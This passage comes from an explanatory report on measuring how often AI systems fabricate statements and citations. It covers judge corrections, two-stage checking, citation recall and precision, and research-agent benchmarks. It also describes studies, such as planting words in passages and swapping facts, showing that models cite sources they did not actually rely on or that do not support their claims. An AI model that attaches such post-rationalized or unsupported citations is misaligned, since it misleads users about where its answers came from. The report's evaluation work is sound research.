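| Human labels alone | 0.100 |

PPI++ does better only because it gives the judge's results a weight near zero, about 0.04. Its standard error is still as large as the fabrication rate, because 1,000 answers contain one fabrication on average.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test, while the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. This is a small drawback when testing a single product, because the tester can draw the calibration set at random from the product's own answers.

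### When a correction makes things worse

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by se + sp − 1, so a mistake in the judge's error rates affects the corrected result more as the judge gets worse. For the judge in the example, the divisor is 0.88 and the effect is small. For the two judges in the second version of FACTS Grounding, it is 0.32 and 0.40, which magnifies mistakes about 3 and 2.5 times.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for judge errors can make a comparison worse when the tester uses one set of error rates for two models. Fiedler compared the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Without correction, two AI judges put it 13 and 12 points behind, and the correction widened the gap to 33 and 22 points. The confidence intervals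 excluded zero in both cases, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Qwen was more accurate.

The correction failed because both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the results were no longer misleadingly confident, but the intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right winner but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

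Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models is sensible, but it misses some problems. Fiedler found no clear difference in these rates on mathematics questions, yet the correction still put Gemma 9 and 6 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor. The same caution applies when a vendor updates its product, because the judge's error rates on the old version's answers may not hold for the new version.

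### Reading everything the judge flags

A judge that is too inaccurate to measure how often a rare event occurs can still help people find cases of it. In two-stage checking, people read every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. People spend time reading false alarms, but can exclude them from the count. The random sample lets them estimate how many fabrications the judge missed.

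In the example of 100,000 answers, people would read the 2,088 flagged answers and confirm 90 fabrications. Suppose they also read 3,000 of the 97,912 unflagged answers and find none. By the rule of three, up to about 0.1 percent of the unflagged answers could still be fabricated:

97,912 × 0.000998 ≈ 98

The tester can report, with 95 percent confidence, that the 100,000 answers contain at most 90 + 98 = 188 fabrications, or 0.19 percent. The true number in this example is 100, since the judge missed ten. If people had found one missed fabrication among the 3,000, the limit on missed fabrications would rise from 98 to about 155.

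A vendor that skips the sample and reports only the 90 confirmed cases assumes that the judge flagged every fabrication. The reported rate is then a lower limit on the true fabrication rate, however carefully people read the flagged answers.

Two-stage checking is not much more precise than reading answers at random. People read 5,088 answers in total. If they had picked that many at random, they would have found about five fabrications on average, which gives an upper bound of about 0.21 percent on the fabrication rate. The main advantage of two-stage checking is that it gives them 90 examples to study and correct instead of five.

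The method also depends on careful readers, and people who have just dismissed hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss real fabrications too. Mixing the unflagged sample with the flagged answers, without marking which is which, at least ensures that readers apply the same standard to both.

### Fifty answers from a midwives' assistant

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) used a version of two-stage checking in which AI did the reading. MAM-AI is a research prototype that answers clinical questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. It runs offline on an Android device and draws on 87 guideline documents.

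Ren tested whether the language model stays within its sources by giving it relevant guideline passages for 2,989 questions, so that poor retrieval could not cause errors. He tested three models, each with three sets of instructions. A detector called Lynx checked every answer, and GPT-5 then classified each flagged answer as contradicting the passages, adding something they did not support, or merely being incomplete. For the model and instructions that the prototype uses, GPT-5 confirmed fabrications in 99 answers, or 3.3 percent.

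Ren knew that Lynx also missed some fabrications. For each of the nine combinations, he had GPT-5 check 50 of the roughly 2,800 answers that Lynx had passed, then scaled the result up to all of them. The estimated fabrication rate for the prototype's combination rose from 3.3 to 23.1 percent. Across all nine combinations, the range rose from 1–7 percent to 19–96 percent.

With the same instructions, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, had the lowest rate before scaling and the highest after. Ren attributes this to long answers. GPT-5 counted sound medical advice as unsupported if it did not appear in the three passages supplied, and longer answers contain more such advice. He therefore published the scaled rates but relied on the lower ones.

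Ren was right to distrust the scaled rates, but that doesn't make the lower ones correct, because they leave out every fabrication that Lynx missed. His definition of an unsupported addition covers any clinical claim that goes beyond the passages, and he counted such claims in flagged answers. Even sound advice is fabricated if the answer attributes it to guidelines that do not contain it.

The sample was also too small. Each of the 50 answers stood for about 57 others, so changing one label moved the estimated rate by almost two percentage points. The scaled figure implies that GPT-5 rejected about ten of the prototype's 50 answers. The 95 percent interval for ten out of 50 runs from 10 to 34 percent, which would put the overall rate between about 13 and 36 percent.

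Even the bottom of that range is four times the unscaled rate, so chance alone can't explain the jump. The more serious problem is that an AI judge did the checking, and scaling multiplied its false alarms along with the fabrications it found. In the second version of FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 27 percent of clean answers. It had different instructions there, but a similar false-alarm rate could produce all ten rejections even if none of the answers contained a fabrication. In another of Ren's tests, GPT-5 was also too strict, accepting that an answer met a criterion almost 19 percentage points less often than physicians did.

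Only people who know the subject can determine how many of the rejected answers were fabricated. If clinicians had read 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers from the prototype's combination and found no fabrications, at most about 28 of the other unflagged answers could have been fabricated. Adding the 99 fabrications that GPT-5 had confirmed, and assuming those labels were right, would have given an upper bound of about 4.3 percent on the fabrication rate.

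## Checking citations against their sources

GPT-5 had to compare each whole answer with three guideline passages when Ren used it to check the midwives' assistant. A citation makes checking easier because the checker can compare one statement with one source.

Citations can fail in three ways. The source may not exist, it may not contain the words quoted from it, or it may not support the statement. A program can check for the first two failures in every answer a product gives. Detecting the third requires judgement, so testers have to estimate how often it happens.

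### Looking up sources and quotations

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free collection of court records. A lawyer can paste a citation into its Citation Lookup page to open the case, if it exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a service that lets developers check a whole brief at once. The service compares the brief's citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags any it cannot find.

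CourtListener may not include every real case, so a flag does not prove that a case is invented. A program that matches only the volume and page numbers will also miss an invented case name attached to real numbers. Links to websites are harder to check, because a program may fail to open a real page that has moved or is behind a paywall.

Quotations are easier, at least when the system has the documents. *Anthropic's new Citations API* (Willison, 2025) describes Citations, a feature that Anthropic launched in January 2025 for developers who build products on its Claude models. A model that writes out a quotation word by word can get the words wrong. Citations avoids this by having software copy the quoted text.

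The software splits the supplied documents into sentences. Claude then writes an answer with references to those sentences, and the software turns each reference into the exact text and its location. *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, gives the example of a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." If Claude answers that the grass is green, the software returns the first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. For a PDF, it returns page numbers.

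In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Claude may choose an irrelevant sentence, but it can't invent one, because it doesn't write the quoted text.

The guarantee does not cover the text of the answer, because Claude still writes that itself and could put its own words in quotation marks. A program would have to search the documents for those words separately. The feature also does not guarantee that every statement has a citation. If a developer asks only for structured data, for example, the response may contain few citations or none. Developers can also add background information that Claude can read but not cite, so a statement based on it would have no source for the user to open.

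Both checks can cover every answer rather than a sample. A computer can search a document for a quotation almost instantly, so a vendor can check each answer before the user sees it and withhold any that fail. This leaves no unchecked outputs to make estimates about, unlike with Pieces's summaries. The remaining risk is that the program makes mistakes, perhaps by misreading a scanned page.

In Anthropic's announcement of its Citations feature, the chief executive of Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, said that Citations "reduced source hallucinations and formatting issues from 10% to 0%" (Anthropic, 2025). The figure combines two kinds of fault, and he did not say how many responses Endex checked or what it counted as a source hallucination.

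Endex's software is designed to prevent badly formatted citations and references to documents that nobody had supplied. If Endex counted only those errors, zero is believable even without a large test. The design does not prevent statements that the cited passages don't support, so if Endex counted those too, the zero means little without a sample size. LexisNexis's promise about "linked" citations also didn't cover whether the sources supported the statements.

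### How an exact quotation can mislead

Suppose an employee returns from a business trip in March and asks the expenses assistant in June whether she can still claim for her meals. The assistant replies, "Yes, you can still claim up to 40 euros a day," and cites the first sentence of the travel policy in full: "You can claim up to 40 euros a day for meals on business trips, with receipts."

The policy exists and the quotation is exact, but the sentence after the quoted passage requires claims to arrive within 30 days of the employee's return. The answer is a fabrication because the policy does not support the statement that she can still apply. A program that compares the quotation with the policy will find nothing wrong, because the assistant did not quote the sentence with the deadline.

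Court decisions present the same problem on a larger scale. If a later court overrules a decision, the text of the old opinion stays the same, and the overruling is recorded in a different document. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it against a benchmark that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped create. To catch a citation to a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for, Hicks recommends "a careful read" and offers no tool.

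Many exact quotations do not support the statements they accompany. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch required language models to back up their findings about biomedical texts with word-for-word quotations. A program could find the quotations in the source in 83 to 91 percent of runs, depending on the model. But only 48 to 79 percent of the findings with evidence passed a check that the quotation supported them. Keeping only the findings that passed improved accuracy but left fewer findings.

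### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure support by citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that help support their statements. Both measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an audit that used the test described earlier of whether a reader would affirm "According to this source, ...".

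A citation that supports only part of a statement counts toward precision if no single citation fully supports the statement but all of its citations together do. Otherwise a system would lose points for combining information from two sources.

Suppose the expenses assistant writes a four-sentence answer. The label A refers to the policy's first sentence, which covers the daily limit and receipts, and B refers to its second, which covers the office and the deadline.

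| Sentence in the answer | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can claim up to 40 euros a day for meals on business trips, with receipts." | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "Send your claim and receipts to the finance office within 30 days of your return." | A, B | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| "The finance office is in room 12." | A, B | Yes, by B | 1 of 2 |
| "It pays claims on the last Friday of the month." | B | No | 0 of 1 |

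citation recall = 3 / 4 = 75 percent

citation precision = (1 + 2 + 1 + 0) / (1 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 4 / 6 = 67 percent

In this answer, one statement in four is fabricated, which matches the 25 percent missing from recall, but the two figures often differ. If the assistant had left the citation off its first sentence, recall would have fallen to 50 percent even though the policy supports that sentence. Low recall can therefore mean that a system fabricates statements or just that it rarely cites its sources.

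Liu and colleagues found both problems in early 2023, when they put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers with AI. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators judged the answers. Three annotators labelled each of 250 randomly chosen answers, and any two agreed more than 82 percent of the time.

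| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

The average recall is a poor substitute for a fabrication rate, though it is often quoted as evidence that half of what these engines wrote was unsupported. Liu and colleagues required a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", which is sensible for measuring whether users can check an answer but not for measuring fabrication. The average also rises to 65 percent without YouChat, whose answers often lacked citations.

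The results depended on the choice of questions, as they did for the legal tools. Average recall was 63 percent for Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44 percent for the Oxford essay questions.

High citation precision does not make an answer useful either. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were precise because the pages supported the statements, but the statements were not about society. Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and how helpful annotators found the answers. However, that correlation is based on the averages of just four search engines, whose helpfulness ratings all lay between 4.34 and 4.62 out of 5.

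### Replacing the annotators with a model

Human audits are slow to repeat, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates the two measures. Systems must answer 3,000 questions, in three equal sets, using 100-word passages from Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages. An entailment model, the kind of classifier Vectara's detector is based on, checks whether passages support a statement.

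For recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a statement and asks the entailment model whether the statement follows from them. A statement with no citation scores zero. For precision, the program tests each citation in two ways:

- does the passage support the statement on its own?
- do the other cited passages still support the statement without it?

A citation is irrelevant and scores zero if the cited passage doesn't support the statement by itself and the other cited passages support it without that one. In the example about room 12, passage A is irrelevant because it doesn't support the statement and B supports it without A. All citations for an unsupported statement also score zero. ALCE cannot recognise partial support directly, as human annotators can, because its entailment model gives only a yes or no.

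On one of the two Wikipedia sets, ChatGPT with five passages had 73.6 percent recall and 72.5 percent precision. On questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, about half the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. Both models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the measures. For example, *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses ALCE's recall and precision to evaluate a small research agent that runs on a laptop.

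Gao and colleagues also showed that a bad answer can easily get a good citation score. A system that returns the first passage it finds and cites it scores almost perfectly on both measures. So does one that returns only the passage's first two sentences. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness, which show that the first answer is much too long and the second is incomplete.

Developers can also use citation recall to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers and kept the one that an entailment model scored highest for recall, which raised recall from 73.6 to 84.8 percent. Part of a gain like this may come from picking answers whose citations the entailment model wrongly accepts. In this case, human evaluators also judged the citations to be better. Vendors should run the same human check before reporting a score that their own system has optimised.

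### From statements to whole answers

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automated system called SourceCheckup to judge whether cited sources support medical statements. They measured support per statement and per answer. They tested seven language models on 800 common medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

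Between 50 and 90 percent of the models' answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments supported these results, but the exact percentages still depend on the automated judge's sensitivity and specificity.

The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that its unsupported statements came in clusters. If each statement had a 30 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17 percent of the time:

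0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Yet slightly more than half of the answers were fully supported. Unless most answers had only one or two statements, some must have contained many unsupported ones. A vendor that samples individual statements should allow for this clustering, as it would for the sentences in hospital summaries.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which journalists took a broader view of sourcing. In June and July 2025, staff of 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions about the news, and some added their own.

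The journalists found a significant issue, one that could materially mislead the user, in 45 percent of answers. According to the EBU and BBC, 31 percent of answers had a significant issue with sourcing. Gemini raised that average considerably with a rate of 72 percent, while the other three assistants were each below 25 percent. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17 percent.

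Even these rates do not measure the share of citations that fail to support their statements. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, lists 14 kinds of sourcing failure. They include missing sources, biased sources, broken links and sources that do not contain the claim.

In some of the examples, the cited source does not support the claim. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk on a Georgian broadcaster's website, and so wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. Checking only that the links worked would not have revealed either error.

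Other answers matched their sources, but the sources were out of date. Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not joined, accurately citing a 2023 article by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Sweden joined in 2024. Like the policy's room number, this error came from an outdated source and is not a fabrication. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source is adequate for the user's needs from whether it exists and supports the claim. In medicine, adequacy depends on details such as a study's design, its age and the patients it covered.

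The assistants seemed to be improving. In the BBC's part of the test, 37 percent of answers had significant issues, down from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study. The EBU planned to look for ways to repeat the research regularly (EBU, 2025). Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026.

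### Research agents with hundreds of sources

Research agents make the problem harder because they search the web repeatedly and write long reports with many citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For every citation, a program tried to open the link. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the statement citing it.

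| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Almost every link from GPT-5.4 worked and led to a relevant page, but the judge found support for fewer than half of its citations. A buyer who clicks on a few links and glances at the pages would trust the citations far too much. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones.

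The method may account for some of the missing support. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without citations, even if the source was cited only for the last one. The judge also had to fail any statement it was uncertain about. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, at most about seven per model, which is too few to measure its error rates for each model.

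The sample of reports was probably smaller than it seems. The study used 130 research queries, but the published success rates all fit 30 queries instead. For example, 96.7 percent of the queries given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to a report with citations, which matches 29 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. GPT-5.4 had more than 2,000 citations, but if they came from only 30 reports, they are far from independent.

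Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links kept working and sources stayed on topic throughout, but the sources supported the claims less often. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. That is plausible, but they did not test this directly. The starting percentages may also be unreliable because they could come from very few citations. The 78.6 percent for GPT-5.4 could be 11 citations out of 14. Still, the decline continues over many steps and appears in both models, so a vendor that tests short answers shouldn't assume that the result holds for long reports.

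*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews two other benchmarks that give quite different figures. On DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 doctoral-level tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On DRACO, which has 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality.

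Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from DeepResearch Bench, yet even their best model scored slightly below the bottom of that range. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the tests pair statements with citations and how strict their judges are, since newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse. A vendor that quotes "94 percent citation accuracy" therefore also has to name the test.

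According to the same review, such benchmarks check whether cited pages support the claims, but not whether the cited addresses exist. If a benchmark drops pages it cannot open, its results leave out invented links. Benchmarks should first run the simpler check of whether each link opens, and report every failed link separately.

### Missing citations and unused sources

Citation precision covers only statements that have citations. If the assistant deleted the citation from its fabricated sentence about Fridays in the four-sentence answer about expenses, precision would rise from 67 to 80 percent, because four of the remaining five citations contribute support, but the answer would still contain the fabrication.

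The benchmark by Onweller and colleagues has a similar gap. It covers uncited sentences that come before a citation in the same passage, but not passages without citations. The researchers suggest that citing selectively may help a model stay accurate. Selective citing may also raise a model's score if the statements the model leaves uncited are the unsupported ones.

Citation recall closes this gap if the tester includes every statement about the world and scores uncited ones as zero, as Liu and colleagues did. A vendor can also have a program flag every uncited sentence before the user sees the answer. People then need to check only a random sample of the cited statements to estimate how often support is missing. They have less to read than if they went through whole documents, but they still have to look beyond the quoted sentence for conditions like the 30-day deadline.

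Even perfect recall and precision do not show that the model used its sources. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any passages, then had a program attach the best-matching passage to each statement. On average, the entailment model found full support for 27 percent of the statements in an answer. Those citations count in full toward both recall and precision, although the passages cannot have influenced what ChatGPT wrote.

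## Citations the model did not rely on

Citations can be correct without being faithful, like those that Gao and colleagues added to finished answers. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- the system retrieved the document
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement

A checker can test the first two by comparing texts, but can't test the third from the finished answer because it concerns how the model produced the statement.

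Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. The system retrieves one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another that only praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. If the model instead learned the answer in training and then picked a document that matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. The user sees the same answer and citation in both cases. Citing the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin" would also be post-rationalization, but an ordinary support check could catch that.

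A correct citation that the model did not rely on is not a fabrication, because the document supports the statement. A lawyer who opens the cited case and finds the holding there has not been misled. The problem arises when a vendor treats a good citation score as evidence that the system will also stick to documents its model has never seen.

### Planting words in another passage

If a model cites the passage it used, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not move the citation, provided the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this in four steps:

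1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copied a few words that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for the same words.

They used Command R+, a model the company Cohere designed for RAG, in a compressed version that fits on a single graphics processor. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia.

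| Passage that received the words | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 57% |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 55% |
| Chosen at random | 12% (116 of 936) |

The 57 percent is the highest of three rates from an experiment designed to provoke unfaithful citations, though people sometimes quote it as the share of AI citations that are unfaithful. It also covers only the cases in which the model repeated the original words, which were 63 to 70 percent of the total. If the model never cited the altered passage for the same point in the remaining cases, the rate over all cases would be 36 to 40 percent.

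Cohere's prompt may also have contributed. It tells the model to choose relevant documents, decide which to cite, write an answer without citations, and then rewrite it with them. Adding citations last could encourage the model to match them to text it has already written.

### The same test without the planted words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and planted four words each time. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

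They also added a control that the original study lacked, which shows how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

For relevant passages that the first answer did not cite, the second share is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the researchers had the model always choose the most probable next token, so it would write the original answer again. The results for these passages were:

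| Dataset | Citations that moved | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The rate at which citations moved varied fivefold across the datasets, although the model and prompt stayed the same. About one citation in eight moved in the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web pages and leads to longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference mattered.

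The control mattered most when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of that passage in the new answer, the model cited it in 79 to 90 percent of cases. Without the planted words, the rate was 100 percent, because the researchers had selected passages the model already cited. The high rates are therefore not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. On RAGTruth, for instance, planting the words reduced the number of cases in which the model cited the passage from all 623 to 558. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that had supplied the words, the rate fell to between 11 and 20 percent.

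### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded the agents mainly for correct final answers, and no part of the reward depended on citing the right passage.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% (36 of 281) | 14.1% (50 of 355) | 14.7% (57 of 387) |
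| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% (38 of 283) | 7.5% (25 of 332) | 12.2% (43 of 352) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% (53 of 383) | 13.6% (59 of 434) | 18.6% (80 of 430) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% (29 of 699) | 3.6% (30 of 823) | 5.9% (52 of 879) |

Only one of the twelve differences from the base model was statistically significant. R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth, with an interval of 1.2 to 4.8 points.

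The other results do not rule out an effect of training. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, half the base model's rate on NQ. The interval for Search-R1 on NQ runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so training could have cut the rate almost in half without the study detecting it. The RAGTruth results are more precise and make an improvement of more than 0.7 points unlikely for any agent.

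The researchers gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair but put the agents in an unfamiliar situation, because they normally run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 percent of the NQ questions, compared with 30 percent for the base model. The results therefore do not show how faithfully the agents cite when they search for themselves.

### What a moved citation shows

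A moved citation shows that a passage's wording can lead the model to cite it, but not that the original answer came from memory. The Qwen model could have read Ledger's name in the passage about him, written its answer from that passage, and then placed the citation by looking for similar words. In that case the document would have caused the statement, and only the placement of the citation would have been unreliable.

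Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words really are in the cartoon summary. They did not read a sample of the moved citations to see how often this explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, and that position may have made a difference.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) offers some evidence for word matching from inside a model. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones made the model start or omit a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer mattered less than they had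 expected, which suggests that citing may run in parallel with answering. But they studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time, and did not trace how it produced its answers.

Other evidence suggests that models do retain some information about where an answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model read a document that gave Tokyo as the capital of France and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then removed or replaced the document, kept the model's stored processing of the question and answer, and asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. None of the four models they tested changed its report. A model that was only comparing the answer with the current document should have changed it. However, the researchers asked about the source directly, and a model may not use the same information when it places citations.

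Tests of commercial products also have to account for random variation. In Selvam and Ghosh (2026), *CITECHOICE*, GPT-5.4 rewrote its final answers from saved search results, and 15 percent of its decisions about whether to cite a particular document changed even though the input was the same. That is as large as the effect of planting on NQ. If a product's answers vary in this way, the tester also needs to rerun the unaltered passages, because the control rate will no longer be zero.

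### Changing the facts

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages by altering them. They looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number has taken it from the passages, while one that repeats the original number has answered from memory.

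Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accepted an altered passage and wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967. But it still dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 when the passages gave 1866, and it cited two of those passages. Excluding unclear cases, the models repeated the original number at these rates:

| Model | Original number repeated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
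| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

The four largest models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as to answers they drew from the passages. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but the largest of these has only 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the trend may not continue in today's leading models.

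Small details of the design had a large effect. The researchers first left passage titles unchanged, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" could still give away the year. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. The same model repeated the original date in 4.6 percent of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 16.3 percent when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date may be good judgement, and does not prove that the model ignored the original passage. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but objected that it looked wrong.

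A model that follows an altered passage may still have drawn its original answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. The test shows which source the model follows when its memory and the documents conflict, but when they agree, either could have produced the answer.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models could not tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. This result reflects a weakness of the detectors, which missed plain contradictions between numbers. The altered passages no longer contained the original number, and none of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory cited a passage containing it, so a careful reader would have rejected those citations. Abbas and colleagues argue instead that support checks cannot detect post-rationalization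 because the model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary documents, but it does not explain their result.

### Removing the evidence

Testers can also delete the cited text. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, measure how much less probable this makes the statement:

necessity = log p(statement | all passages) − log p(statement | all passages except the cited text)

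They also measure sufficiency, which is whether the statement remains probable when the model sees only the cited text. Both measures helped them train a model to choose better citations.

Deleting a passage can fail to show that the model relied on it, because the statement stays probable if another passage contains the same fact or the model remembers it. When Abbas and colleagues removed one passage at a time, the results separated the two kinds of answer only slightly better than guessing, with scores of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

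Deleting text can also disturb a model for unrelated reasons, so this test needs a control too. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) compared removing the answer from the supplied text with making a placebo edit. In all twelve comparisons, removing the answer changed the score by over 25 points more than the placebo did, on a 100-point scale. The systems tested clearly depended on the supplied text for many of their answers.

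A good test should also check that answers stay the same when only the wording of the evidence changes. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), an agent kept its answer in 92 percent of such cases. When the researchers changed what the evidence supported, the agent correctly changed its answer or declined to answer in 69 percent of cases. In some of the remaining 31 percent, the agent may have answered from memory, but it could also have misread the new text.

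### Familiar facts and private documents

Some models now remember certain public documents well enough to cite them without looking them up. *NitiBench+* (2026) had models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked whether the sections they cited existed. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, while GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9 percent. A legal product built on either Claude model could pass a check for invented sections even if its search step never worked.

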